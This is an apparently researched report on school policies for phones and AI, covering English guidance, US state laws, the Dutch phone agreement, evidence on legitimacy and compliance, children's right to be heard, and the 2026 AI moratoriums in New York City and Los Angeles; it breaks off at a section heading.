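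In *Smartphone bans alone fail to equip children for healthy use of technology*, the University of Birmingham team has since argued for going beyond bans to include age-appropriate design and education. This would require product rules as well as action by schools.

The team's next study concerns a rule that also applies at home. The UK will restrict social media for under-16s from April 2027, and the University of Birmingham's *SMART Schools and SMART Schools+* describes plans to survey about 800 pupils at 16 schools before and after the change. This avoids comparing schools that chose different rules. But the restriction will apply to the whole country at once, so the study will have no unaffected English schools for comparison.

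### What the rules cost in staff time

A restrictive rule might be worth having if it saved teachers work, even if it didn't improve well-being. In *Health economics analysis of restrictive school smartphone policies in secondary schools*, Perry, Goodyear and colleagues (2026) asked a senior member of staff at each school how much time colleagues spent on the phone policy. Usable answers came from twenty schools.

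| Staff time per school per week | Restrictive schools | Permissive schools |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching staff | 75 hours | 94 hours |
| Non-teaching staff | 12 hours | Half an hour |
| Heads and senior leaders | 15 hours | 13 hours |
| Total | 102 hours | 108 hours |

Each total equals more than three full-time jobs. In permissive schools, teachers spent the most time recording incidents. In restrictive schools, they spent the most time talking to parents, messaging them and meeting pupils. Stricter rules may change how teachers spend this time more than they reduce it.

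After adjusting for differences between the schools, Perry and colleagues estimated that restrictive policies cost £94 less per pupil per year, with a plausible range from a saving of £229 to an extra cost of £41. They estimated about a 90% chance that restrictive policies were cost-effective, based on what the National Health Service is normally prepared to pay for better quality of life. When they used a measure of mental well-being instead, the chance fell to between 56% and 59%.

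The evidence is less certain than the 90% figure suggests. The raw totals differ by only six hours a week, and most of the estimated saving appears only after adjustment for eight school characteristics, which is a lot for a sample of 20 schools. The calculation also relies on one person's estimate of everyone else's time and leaves out the price of lockable pouches. But the study gives a useful warning about enforcement, because schools spend about 100 hours a week on it even when the rule is familiar and staff can see and confiscate the object.

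### How American phone rules moved to the states

Prinstein and Evans (2026) write in *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* that in 2018 American schools still largely left phone restrictions to individual teachers. Yet in a survey published in 2020, *Cell Phone Use Policies in US Middle and High Schools*, 97% of the middle schools that replied had a phone policy. That figure may be too high, since only 18% of the schools surveyed replied. A school can also have a policy and let teachers decide how to apply it.

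Some districts then adopted one rule for all their schools, and a few bought pouches for every student. After Florida passed its law in 2023, other states quickly followed. By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on student phones, 22 of them dating from that year. *Map shows states banning phones in classrooms as Pennsylvania signs bill* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Education Commission of the States counted at least 40 states in July 2026. In August, the US Department of Education said that states and local communities should decide how schools use technology.

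A count of 40 states includes some that only tell districts to write a policy, so the laws are less alike than the total makes them look. The table compares the main legal forms with England's.

| Legal form | What the central rule settles | What it leaves to districts or schools |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a policy | That a written policy exists | Whether, when and how to restrict phones |
| Ban in lessons, as in Florida's 2023 law | No phones during teaching | Breaks and lunch |
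| Bell-to-bell ban, as in Pennsylvania | No phones all day, with set exceptions | A policy that puts the ban into practice |
| England's duty to follow guidance unless there is good reason not to | An expectation that schools will be phone-free | How to achieve it, and exceptions for individual pupils |

A district required to have a policy could comply by writing down what it already does. Ohio's law on school AI policies imposes the same kind of requirement. Pennsylvania's phone law, which Governor Josh Shapiro signed on 26 October 2026, leaves schools much less choice. By the start of the 2027–28 school year, schools must forbid students to have or use phones during lessons, lunch, recess and the time between classes. The law covers private schools too and allows exceptions for medical needs, disabilities, language learning and some approved teaching.

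It is unclear whether students learn more under bell-to-bell bans than under bans in lessons only. Burland and colleagues found similar gains in test scores under both, although the doubt about earlier trends in those states applies here too. Test scores are in any case a poor way to judge a ban at lunch, where the aim is usually to get students talking to each other.

### England's guidance becomes a legal duty

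England introduced its central rule differently. In February 2024, the government advised schools to prohibit phones throughout the day, but schools had no specific legal duty to consider that advice. The February 2026 version of the Department for Education's *Mobile phones in schools* set a firmer expectation that every school would be phone-free by default. Heads could choose how to do this, for instance by providing lockers or collecting phones in the morning. They also had to make exceptions for some pupils, such as those with diabetes who use a phone to monitor their blood sugar.

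Ofsted's *What the government's updated guidance on mobile phones means for school inspections* (2026) called the guidance statutory in January, but the department still labelled it non-statutory a month later. In April, ministers announced that they would give it legal force, according to a briefing by the law firm Wrigleys, *Mobile phones in schools guidance to become statutory* (2026).

The guidance became statutory on 29 June 2026. Under the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, heads or school proprietors "must have regard to" it. In English law, that means they must consider it properly and need a good reason to depart from it. This is stronger than advice, but it is not a statutory ban on phones. Wood (2026) notes in *KCSiE 2026* that the substance of the guidance did not change.

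The duty does not cover devices that a school provides, so the phone guidance applies to a chatbot on a pupil's own phone but not to the same chatbot on a school laptop.

Ministers now want schools to go further. In November, the education secretary, Lucy Powell, said that children should not use smartphones at any point in the school day (Self, 2026, *Schools told to keep phones 'inaccessible' all day under strengthened guidance*). New guidance from September 2027 will discourage schools from letting pupils keep phones in their bags but will not forbid it completely (Whittaker, 2026, *Ministers to change mobile phones in schools guidance..again*). The government has not yet published the wording, but it is moving towards the kind of rule that After Babel wanted the Birmingham team to test, which only four schools in that study had.

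### Whether the laws changed what schools did

In England, the central rule mostly made official what schools were already doing. Before the 2024 guidance, 1,245 of the 1,341 schools on the Birmingham team's list of schools to invite (93%) already banned recreational phone use all day. The list left out schools whose phone policy the researchers could not find, so the national share may have been lower. The Department for Education's *Communicating your policy for prohibiting the use of mobile phones in schools* cites later research by the Children's Commissioner, in which 99.8% of primary schools and 90% of secondary schools limited or restricted phones. Most of the permissive schools in the Birmingham study would also meet this looser definition.

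In a national survey for 2024–25, 58% of secondary pupils said that people used phones without permission in at least some lessons. Only 16% said that everyone followed the phone rules all of the time, according to figures the department gave in November 2026. So most English schools had a rule but had trouble enforcing it, and a duty to consider guidance does little directly to improve enforcement. It may at least help heads who fear parents' objections to defend their rules.

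American laws could change practice more, at least where they extended a ban from lessons to the whole day. Phone activity fell in the Florida district that Figlio and Özek studied, which suggests that central rules can change what students do. But that district also confiscated phones and suspended students, so a state that only requires a written policy has no reason to expect the same result.

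For an English school that already has a ban, money for lockers or staff time to enforce it would probably do more than another change to the guidance. Caroline Voaden, the Liberal Democrats' schools spokesperson, supported the stronger guidance but said that the government must fund it, because schools cannot easily afford secure storage.

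## What surveys and interviews show about acceptance of rules

School rules on phones depend on most pupils choosing to follow them, and rules on AI for homework depend on this even more. Surveys can show whether pupils, parents and teachers accept a rule, but people may accept it for different reasons.

### A say, a fair process and good results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, described two of these reasons in *Governing in Europe* (1999). People may accept a decision because they or their representatives had a say in it (input legitimacy) or because it solves their problems (output legitimacy). In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, who studies European politics, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the officials handling the decision explain themselves, listen to the people affected and answer for their mistakes.

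A school rule can do well on one ground and badly on another. If a head teacher replaced the ordinary chatbot on the school's laptops with a guarded tutor without asking anyone, exam marks might rise, but the students would have had no say. If the next head let the students vote and they brought the ordinary chatbot back, their marks would probably be lower, judging by the Turkish trial. Either rule could also fail on process if one teacher punished hidden AI use, another ignored it, and an accused student had nobody to appeal to.

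Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for people having little say in the rules, and that a strong say can partly make up for poor results. A careful process cannot replace either, but a biased or secretive one can discredit both. A school therefore gains little from repeated consultation evenings about a rule that does not work, and it can lose a lot by enforcing a good rule unfairly.

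### The Dutch agreement on phones

The Netherlands tried to give a national phone rule all three kinds of support without passing a law. After months of talks with pupils, parents, teachers, school leaders and researchers, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, sent parliament a one-sentence agreement in July 2023. Under the agreement, pupils may not use phones or other devices in class unless they need them for the lesson. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Landelijke afspraken mobiele telefoons in de klas* (2023), the ministry made the agreement with organisations of secondary schools and teachers, the parents' organisation Ouders & Onderwijs and the pupils' union LAKS.

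It took effect in secondary schools in January 2024 and in primary and special schools the following school year. Schools had to allow for pupils with medical or support needs, but they could decide what happened at lunch, where phones were kept and how to punish pupils who broke the rule. Dijkgraaf wrote that this kept ownership of the issue closer to schools, teachers and pupils.

He also kept a law in reserve in case the agreement failed, which made the agreement less voluntary than it looks. Scharpf described this kind of bargaining as taking place in "the shadow of hierarchy", because each party knows that the government may impose an outcome if the talks fail.

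*Ban on phones in the classroom welcomed by teachers and parents* (DutchNews, 2023) reported the signatories' own reasons for wanting a common rule. The teachers' union AOb said that 73% of its members in secondary education wanted a national ban in class. Lobke Vlaming, the director of Ouders & Onderwijs, said it was hard for a parent to be the only one saying no, which is the problem the TikTok experiment measured. LAKS accepted that phones were a distraction in lessons but described them as part of pupils' lives.

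Local freedom has produced some sensible differences. All three secondary schools in the town of Nijkerk make pupils leave their phones at home or in a locker, but one, Corlaer College, lets pupils use them in the school yard because it expects that many would otherwise wander off into the neighbourhood (*Nijkerkse middelbare scholieren laten mobieltje al in kluis (of thuis)*, Nijkerk.nieuws.nl, 2026). A ministry would be unlikely to know this about a single school.

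In October 2026 the government went further and called on all schools to keep phones away for the whole day from January. It has no power to order this, so the education ministry will try to negotiate another agreement, according to *Cabinet wants phones out of schools from January* (Quell, 2026).

### What school leaders said about it

The ministry commissioned two research institutes, the Kohnstamm Institute and Oberon, to evaluate the agreement. For *Monitoring landelijke afspraak mobiele telefoons en andere devices in de klas*, Carrión Braakman, Krepel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 317 secondary schools in autumn 2024 and 313 primary schools in early 2025. Heads and other managers gave most of the secondary schools' answers.

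Almost every secondary school had a phone rule by then, and 83% said that pupils used devices less for non-educational purposes. When asked about the agreement's effects, 75% reported better concentration and 59% reported better well-being and a better social climate, but only 28% reported better results.

These figures are weak evidence of what the agreement did for pupils. The researchers asked the person responsible for the phone policy whether it had worked. They had no comparison schools, and nobody measured concentration. The organisations that negotiated the agreement sat on the study's advisory group, which helped prepare the questionnaire and discussed the interim findings. Those organisations then reviewed the results with the government, which told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they were very satisfied and wanted schools to stay on course.

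Leaders' answers about simple facts were not very consistent either. In late 2023, 80% of secondary schools said they had already written a policy in line with the agreement. A year later, only 38% said their policy had started before January 2024. The two surveys did not reach exactly the same schools, and some leaders may have given the date of a later revision, but the gap is still large for a question about a date.

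The leaders reported much less improvement than they had hoped for, which they probably would not have done if they only wanted to defend their policy. Before the agreement started, 69% had expected better results and 72% had expected better well-being and a better climate. The small share who saw better results is also consistent with the American studies of phone pouches, in which test scores barely changed.

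The six focus groups for secondary schools included 21 teachers and support staff, but only three pupils and two parents. Staff thought that pupils now used their phones much less in lessons. The pupils said that many of their classmates kept a phone in their bag and took it out when the teacher was not looking. Three pupils, all from the pre-university track, are too few to show how common this is, but a manager filling in a questionnaire is unlikely to know about it.

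Staff named colleagues as the main obstacle. Enthusiasm had faded since the start, and when some teachers stopped enforcing the rule, the others had more arguments with pupils. Two teachers said their schools gave a prize to whoever confiscated the most phones, and that this worked well. The prize may have motivated staff, but pupils are unlikely to think the process fair when teachers are competing to take their phones.

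The national agreement helped schools that had been afraid to act alone. Some had worried that a strict rule would reduce their enrolments, and that worry went away once nearly every school had one. The agreement was a useful source of pressure for 58% of secondary schools. Staff in the focus groups preferred it to a law, partly because they thought the government could not enforce one.

School leaders were more divided. About 51% were satisfied with the use of an agreement, 30% wanted a national ban and almost 10% thought the agreement had been unnecessary. In the evaluation's factsheet, Kohnstamm Instituut's *Monitoringsonderzoek Landelijke afspraak mobiele telefoons en andere devices* (2025), the share wanting stronger legislation is 33%. Among primary school leaders, 73% were satisfied, but few of their pupils had ever brought a phone to class.

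### Parents came round faster than their children

Ouders & Onderwijs has surveyed parents about the phone rules every year. Its *Ouders over mobieltjes in de klas* (2025) covers 1,143 parents of children aged 10 or older, and its *De Staat van de Ouder* (2026) updates some of the figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who support a ban in class | 80% | 88% | 87% |
| Parents who support a ban in the whole school | 54% | 64% | Nearly 75% |
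| Children who support a ban in class, according to their parents | 45% | 53% | |
| Children who support a ban in the whole school, according to their parents | 17% | 28% | |
| Schools with a whole-school ban, according to parents | 30% | 36% | 48% |

The organisation's English summary, *Parents and children more positive about mobile phone ban* (2025), reports parents' support for a whole-school ban in 2025 as 56% instead of 64%. Both figures are higher than the 36% it reports from before the agreement, so support rose in either case.

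Parents may have changed their minds because they saw the rule working, or because public opinion turned against phones at the same time. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but in the randomised trial of phone boxes in India, living with a ban made students more supportive. Experience of the rule therefore probably persuaded at least some of the Dutch parents. Dutch staff noticed something similar among pupils. The older ones resisted the rule, while first-years had never known the school without it.

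The figures for children are less reliable because parents answered for them. Eurydice's *Netherlands* (2025), a country report from the European Commission's network on education systems, suggests that most pupils became positive about the rule once they were used to it. Even the parents' answers do not support this claim for a whole-school ban.

### How many pupils had a say

Pupils' own answers were less positive. *Unplugged and Unheard* (Brummer and Achterberg, 2025) reports answers from 170 Dutch students aged 14 to 17, collected in May and June 2024. Only 29 of them (17%) had any part in shaping their school's phone policy, most often through a survey or the student council. Just one reported being involved throughout the process. Five of the 29 said they still felt unheard because the school had not acted on what they said.

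Yet 73% of the secondary schools in the national evaluation said that pupils had been involved. Both figures could be right. If a school of 600 pupils consults a student council of 12, it can truthfully say that pupils took part, although 98% of them did not. A council can represent the other pupils, but only if they know about it and the school takes it seriously. One student told Brummer and Achterberg that the council had agreed with the principal to store phones in each classroom, but that the school board then decided on a complete ban.

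English schools may have consulted even less. Victoria Goodyear, who led the Birmingham study of 30 schools, said that senior leaders had written most of the phone policies and had rarely consulted pupils, parents or even classroom teachers. As a result, she said, some schools kept phones away from pupils all day but set homework on phone apps (Anderson, 2025, *Banning Cellphones*). Parents trying to limit screen time in the evening would have quickly noticed this conflict.

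Brummer and Achterberg also asked students to grade their school's policy from 0 to 10.

| Phone rule | Students who had a say | Students who had no say |
|---|---|---|
| Phones allowed outside lessons | 6.5 (19 students) | 6.1 (78 students) |
| Phones not allowed outside lessons | 6.5 (7 students) | 4.8 (24 students) |

Under the stricter rule, students who had a say gave a grade 1.7 points higher. Brummer and Achterberg conclude that having a say seems to matter more for satisfaction than the rule itself. That conclusion depends heavily on seven students. If grades typically vary by about two points between students, chance would often produce a gap of nearly a point between groups this small. The students also came from a study of twins, so some probably attended the same school as their twin, which makes the groups effectively even smaller.

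Students who had no say clearly cared about the rule itself, because they graded the stricter version 1.3 points lower. Many students also asked for clearer rules and stricter enforcement, because one teacher punished a visible phone at once while another gave three warnings. That complaint was about the process, so a school could address it without changing what the rule forbids.

### Whether fairness leads to compliance

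Students who like a rule do not necessarily follow it. Most of the evidence on the link between approving of a rule and following it comes from research on law and policing. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, and their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won their case.

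A 2011 study by Sandra Way found a similar pattern in American schools, using national data on students first surveyed in 1988. Teachers rated students as less disruptive if those students saw the school's authority as legitimate and got on well with their teachers. They rated students as more disruptive if those students thought their school was strict.

These are associations, and the cause could run the other way. A student who often disrupts lessons gets punished more, and may then decide that the rules are unfair. A calm school with good teachers could also have both fair rules and well-behaved students without one causing the other.

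Experiments can better test whether voting on a rule changes behaviour. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had small groups of university students play a game in which each player could gain by not cooperating with the others. The groups voted on whether to fine players who didn't cooperate. A computer then decided at random whether to count the vote or to choose for them. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how people had voted. This is causal evidence that a vote can change behaviour, and it agrees with Elinor Ostrom's experiments, in which groups that chose their own fines did best. But a pupil in a school of 600 has much less influence over a vote than a player in a small laboratory group.

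An experiment in schools also supports treating students fairly. Jason Okonofua and two colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 31 maths teachers at five American middle schools to one of two short online exercises. One group read and wrote about understanding the point of view of students who misbehave, and the other about using technology. Over the school year, 4.8% of the first group's students were suspended, compared with 9.6% of the second group's. Suspensions depend on adults' actions as well as students', so the result doesn't measure how much the students' behaviour improved.

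Top-down attempts to add fairness can also backfire. Australian drivers thought better of police officers who followed a polite, explanatory script at roadside breath tests, but when Scottish officers tried something similar, drivers became slightly less satisfied. A school that reads out a script about valuing students' views may likewise leave students slightly less satisfied.

Researchers do not seem to have tested experimentally whether pupils comply with a phone or AI rule they helped to write. Dal Bó's design would suit such an experiment. A school could choose two AI homework rules it would accept and let every class vote between them. It would tell everyone in advance that the vote would decide the rule in a random half of the classes and a lottery would decide it in the rest. The school could then compare classes that got the same rule by vote and by lottery, looking at how often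 students disclosed AI use or could explain their own essays.

### What people think about rules for AI

There is more survey evidence on what people think of AI in schools than on who they want to make the rules. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), the American research organisation RAND reported that 61% of parents thought more use of AI would harm students' critical thinking. So did 48% of middle school students and 55% of high school students, but only 22% of school district leaders.

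A district leader who writes an AI policy alone is therefore likely to see the risk differently from most parents and about half of students. The leaders may know more, or they may be too close to the vendors, but either way they would have to explain themselves to people who start out disagreeing. However, a parent who expects harm does not necessarily want a ban, and someone who wants a ban may not mind whether a school or a legislature imposes it. The parents who campaigned for a pause on AI in New York City's classrooms were asking a central authority for it.

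In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. This does not mean that they would trust their school boards more.

Many students do not know or understand their school's rule on AI, so they could not give an informed opinion of it. Some of their schools had no rule, since RAND found that only 45% of principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI. Similarly, Ouders & Onderwijs found that many Dutch parents do not know what their children learn about AI at school, although they see good uses for AI, such as having a chatbot quiz a child before a test.

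Support for one rule can also be taken as support for another. In June 2026, three Dutch members of parliament argued in *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (Boomsma, Rooderkerk and Van der Werf, 2026) that it is very hard to keep AI out of homework and school assignments. They asked the government to speed up a rule that keeps phones at home or in a locker all day. But locking up phones at school does not keep AI out of homework, and school staff in the national evaluation said that pupils had already moved to laptops to get on social media. The parents who support phone lockers mostly had concentration and conversation in mind, and nobody asked them whether they also wanted the lockers as a rule on AI.

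### The child's right to be heard

In addition to their argument about satisfaction, Brummer and Achterberg call participation a fundamental right of young people, which would hold even if having a say had no effect on compliance. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her. Adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have ratified the convention. The United States is the only UN member that has not, so a student in New York cannot rely on it.

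The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the convention to technology in General Comment 25 (2021), after consulting more than 700 children and young people. The committee asks governments to involve children when they make laws and policies on the digital environment, and companies to consider children's views when they design their services. General comments interpret the convention but do not bind states in the way the treaty does.

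Article 12 gives children the right to be heard but leaves the decision to adults, so a school may listen to its students and still block companion chatbots. But an earlier comment from the same committee says that whoever makes the decision should tell the child how they considered her views. By that standard, the school board that overrode its student council's agreement on phone storage owed the council at least an explanation.

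Article 5 of the convention also requires states to respect parents' right to guide their children in a way that suits the child's "evolving capacities". A mother can reasonably decide that her 9-year-old will not use a chatbot at all, but she needs a better reason to decide the same for a 17-year-old, who may soon have to use AI at work. General Comment 25 similarly says that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate. By that standard, reading all of a 16-year-old's chatbot conversations would be hard to defend unless her parents had a specific worry about her safety.

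A parent's authority also covers only her own child. If 61% of the parents at a school want no AI in lessons, they still have no parental authority over the children of the other 39%. They need the school to decide, and the school must explain its decision to both groups. It could let individual families opt out of a chatbot that helps with maths practice, but not out of a rule on honest grading, because that rule protects other students only if it covers everyone.

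A student vote can also be unfair to a minority. If 540 of a school's 600 pupils voted to remove all AI from the classroom, pupils would have had a real say, but the 60 who lost might include a girl with dyslexia who relies on an AI reading aid. She would give up far more than her classmates. The school should settle her exception before the vote and tell pupils that they are not voting on it.

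## City, state and national rules for AI in classrooms

New York City asked the public about AI in its schools in 2026 and changed its rule in response. Los Angeles announced its own restrictions on the same day as New York, at a committee meeting, surprising the school board members present. Both cities had previously banned ChatGPT and soon reversed those decisions.

### The first bans

Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, weeks after its release, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. By May 2023, New York's chancellor, David Banks, wanted to embrace the chatbot, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said he was looking into a more permissive policy.

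Education Week (2023) reported that Banks and his team had seen teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI and check the accuracy of its answers. Officials can learn from a visit like that what good teachers do with a chatbot, but little about the rest of the city's 1,600 schools.

For almost three years after that, New York had no firm citywide policy. Many schools wrote their own rules, and many others avoided the subject. The city did not track what each school did, so it missed a chance to learn from a large experiment in local rule-making. In 2026 it surveyed schools about their use of AI but declined to release the results, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

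### A draft that left the choice to teachers

On 24 March 2026 the city published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green lights. Most of it concerned teachers and other staff. Almost all student use got a yellow light, which in practice left the decision to each teacher. The draft also did not address what to do about students who used AI at home to write their essays, the question many teachers cared about most.

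The Education Department had involved some parents in drafting it. Thomas Sheppard, who chaired the parents' subcommittee of its data privacy working group, said in a release by New York City Public Schools (2026) that he was pleased with the partnership. Many other parents were furious. The city received more than 6,000 comments during the 45-day comment period, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). Students and everyone else submitted at most a tenth of the comments.

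Kamar Samuels, who had become chancellor in January, admitted in May that "we missed the mark". He had expected families to be afraid of AI, but he heard anger instead, along with distrust of public institutions and of the companies that sell software to schools. Part of the opposition was therefore about who was making the decision and whether parents could trust them, and a better list of permitted uses would not have fixed that part.

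Pressure for a pause grew over the summer. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people had signed a petition for a two-year moratorium by late May, and that 29 of the 51 City Council members called in June for a pause. The department postponed its final guidance. In July, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026), Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until the guidance was ready. The freeze lasted nearly two months.

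It is hard to say how representative the campaign was. Even if every signature on the petition came from a different student's parent, the signers would be the parents of about 0.3% of the students in the city's schools. People who object to a draft are also more likely to comment on it than people who think it is fine. But more than half of the council members, who answer to voters across the city, took the campaign's side.

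### The one-year moratorium

Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced the new policy on 2 September 2026, eight days before term started. It covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students, from the programme for two-year-olds (2-K) through eighth grade. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, published by New York City Public Schools, sets out the details.

| Group | Generative AI | Individual screen time in class |
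|---|---|---|
| 2-K to grade 2 | No student use | None |
| Grades 3 to 5 | No student use | At most 30 minutes a day recommended |
| Grades 6 to 8 | No student use | At most 45 minutes a day recommended |
| Grades 9 to 12 | AI literacy lessons, career programmes and five pilots | No limit |
| Teachers | Allowed for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading, monitoring behaviour or decisions about students | |

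Schools may not use companion chatbots in any grade. High school students have to take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its proper uses. Those in career programmes such as coding may also use the AI tools their course requires, with a teacher supervising.

The five pilots are more like the guarded tutor in the Turkish trial than like ordinary ChatGPT. Quill has students find evidence in a text for about 15 minutes a week. Edia coaches them through mathematics problems for 20 minutes a week, in class only. Students in the Brisk Teaching pilot work through activities their teachers have set up, those in the Playlab pilot examine AI output for bias, and those in Intel AI-Ready Schools build an AI project over a semester. No student may take part in more than one pilot.

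According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), up to 50,000 students can join the pilots, with no more than five classes in each high school. With 30 students in a class, a school could enrol 150, so filling every place would take more than 330 high schools. Actual enrolment will probably be well below 50,000.

Mamdani explained to reporters that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). That exception excludes Google DeepMind's own trial with junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. It is reasonable to discount a company's research, but this trial was randomised and its plan was registered in advance,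 so it deserves some weight.

The mayor's argument puts the burden of proof on the product. It requires only a lack of good evidence that AI helps a seven-year-old, not evidence that it does harm. This is a sensible standard for young children, who lose little by waiting a year. The city applied a looser standard to its high school pilots, which it chose because they protect privacy and leave the thinking to the student. The pilots are supposed to test whether they improve learning.

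Disabled students keep any assistive technology in their individualized education plan or 504 plan, which record the support an American school must give them. The law requires schools to provide this technology whatever their AI policy. The clearest example officials gave was software that lets students with severe cerebral palsy type with their eyes. This software mainly needs an exemption from the screen limits. Students learning English can still use an app that translates between them and their teachers.

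The policy also promises disabled students and English learners other "necessary tools" outside these plans, but does not list them all. A teacher whose student has dyslexia but no formal plan may have to decide alone whether an AI reading aid is necessary. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, suggested raising such cases with the school's coordinator for special education plans.

### The list of 38 products

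The mayor said the city would drop more than 38 programs that schools had been allowed to use, or switch off their AI features, but he did not name them. Reporters needed more than a month to get the list. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) revealed on 23 October that the list included widely used reading and mathematics curriculums, assessment tools and a chatbot that the Education Department had developed.

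Several of the companies said their products did not contain the kind of AI the city had prohibited, and that they did not know why they were on the list. The department replied that it was restricting particular features and was working out with each company whether those features could be switched off. A few companies had already switched them off and had permission to continue.

Some of this confusion comes from the city's definition of generative AI, which covers software that makes something new, such as a paragraph or a picture, when a user asks for it. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a program that listens to a child read aloud and then picks one of 500 stored passages may create nothing new. Parents who dislike the idea of a child talking to a machine would probably object to both equally. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose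 children were learning to read by talking to AI programs.

The city's account of how it reviews software is also inconsistent. In the announcement, the mayor promised an exhaustive review that would include evidence of a tool's effect on learning. But according to the schools' policy page, the approval process currently checks data privacy and security, and the city is committed to building the capacity to judge effectiveness. For now, officials can bar a tool because it generates text, but they have no regular way to find out whether it helps students learn.

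Principals also face a longer wait. They can buy software costing less than $25,000 directly from a vendor, but any new request now needs an extra review by the department's technology, legal and contracts teams. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, worried that individual schools and teachers would be left to work out after the fact whether the software they already used was allowed.

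### How Los Angeles found out

Los Angeles had a more permissive rule until September. Students aged 13 and older could use approved AI tools under school supervision after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. In June the elected school board voted for strict limits on screen time but set no new limits on AI. It created a committee to recommend an AI policy by the following year.

At that committee's first meeting, on 2 September, district staff explained that software was now blocking every generative AI tool on student laptops and tablets. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that this surprised people in the room. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, a group that had come to demand a moratorium, changed their speeches at the podium to thank the district instead. Nick Melvoin, one of three board members on the committee, said the change did not seem to be well publicised.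 The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had not expected it either, though she largely agreed with it.

The block affects an estimated 378,000 students of all ages, so a 17-year-old in Los Angeles now has less access to AI at school than one in a New York pilot. The district told K-12 Dive that it would keep the block in place while it reviewed classroom uses and safeguards. Students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices, unless they sign in with their district account.

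The two decisions look similar in the headlines, but the cities reached them very differently.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the chancellor he appoints | District staff, before the board's committee had met |
| Notice | Eight days before term | Already in force when staff announced it |
| Public input | About 6,500 comments on an earlier draft | Parents had campaigned, but the district did not consult on the block |
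| Exemptions for disabled students | Written into the policy | None in the first reports |
| Duration | One school year, with the option to extend | The 2026–27 school year, while the committee works |
| Plans for evaluation | A "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, and a report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

Federal disability law applies in Los Angeles too, so the district must still provide the technology a student's plan requires. But a filter that blocks everything labelled as AI could accidentally include that technology, and a family would then have to notice and complain.

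Los Angeles was faster because it only had to change a setting, which would also make its rule easier to undo. New York has to renegotiate features with dozens of companies, some of whose products are part of the curriculum. In both cities, however, politics may be a bigger obstacle to reversal than technology. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any loosening, which neither city faced when it dropped its ChatGPT ban in 2023. The city has to review a rule that has an end date, but its decision may not be neutral.

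Neither city was fully open. New York held a press conference, answered questions and published its policy, but withheld the survey and the list of products. Los Angeles published a schedule of committee meetings through April 2027, so the public can now follow the discussion, but staff had already made the decision. Gonez and her colleagues, who report to an elected board, could still recommend something different.

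### What the cities could learn by April

New York is forming a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, union representatives, elected officials and experts to evaluate the moratorium and the pilots. It will report in April 2027, about seven months into the policy. New York State gives its annual tests for grades 3 to 8 in the spring, so the coalition will probably have to write its recommendations without that year's results.

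The city will also have trouble finding a comparison group, because the moratorium started in every elementary and middle school at once. It could compare schools that had used AI heavily with those that had used it little, as Figlio and Özek did with phones in Florida, but it would need to know how much each school used AI before September. The city's unpublished survey might contain that information.

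Amira, a digital reading tutor, was in use in 222 schools when the city decided to switch off the tutor's AI. Researchers might be able to study the effect by comparing changes in early reading scores at those schools and at similar schools that never used Amira. They would have to allow for anything else that changed at the same time, including the new screen limits, which probably affect schools that use a lot of software more than others.

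The pilots have a different weakness, which is that any high school may apply, so those that take part will tend to have principals and teachers who are keen on AI. If more classes apply for Quill than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and give all the classes that applied the same writing test, without AI, at the end of the year. That would cost little. The AI Moratorium Coalition, the alliance of parents, students and teachers that campaigned for the two-year pause, has complained that the city lacks measures for judging the tools.

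Other districts may not wait for New York's results. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium. Some education technology experts told K-12 Dive they worried about the effects on other districts. If many districts copy New York before anyone knows how its policy has worked, they will lose the main advantage of letting one city go first.

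### The case for a pause and the case against

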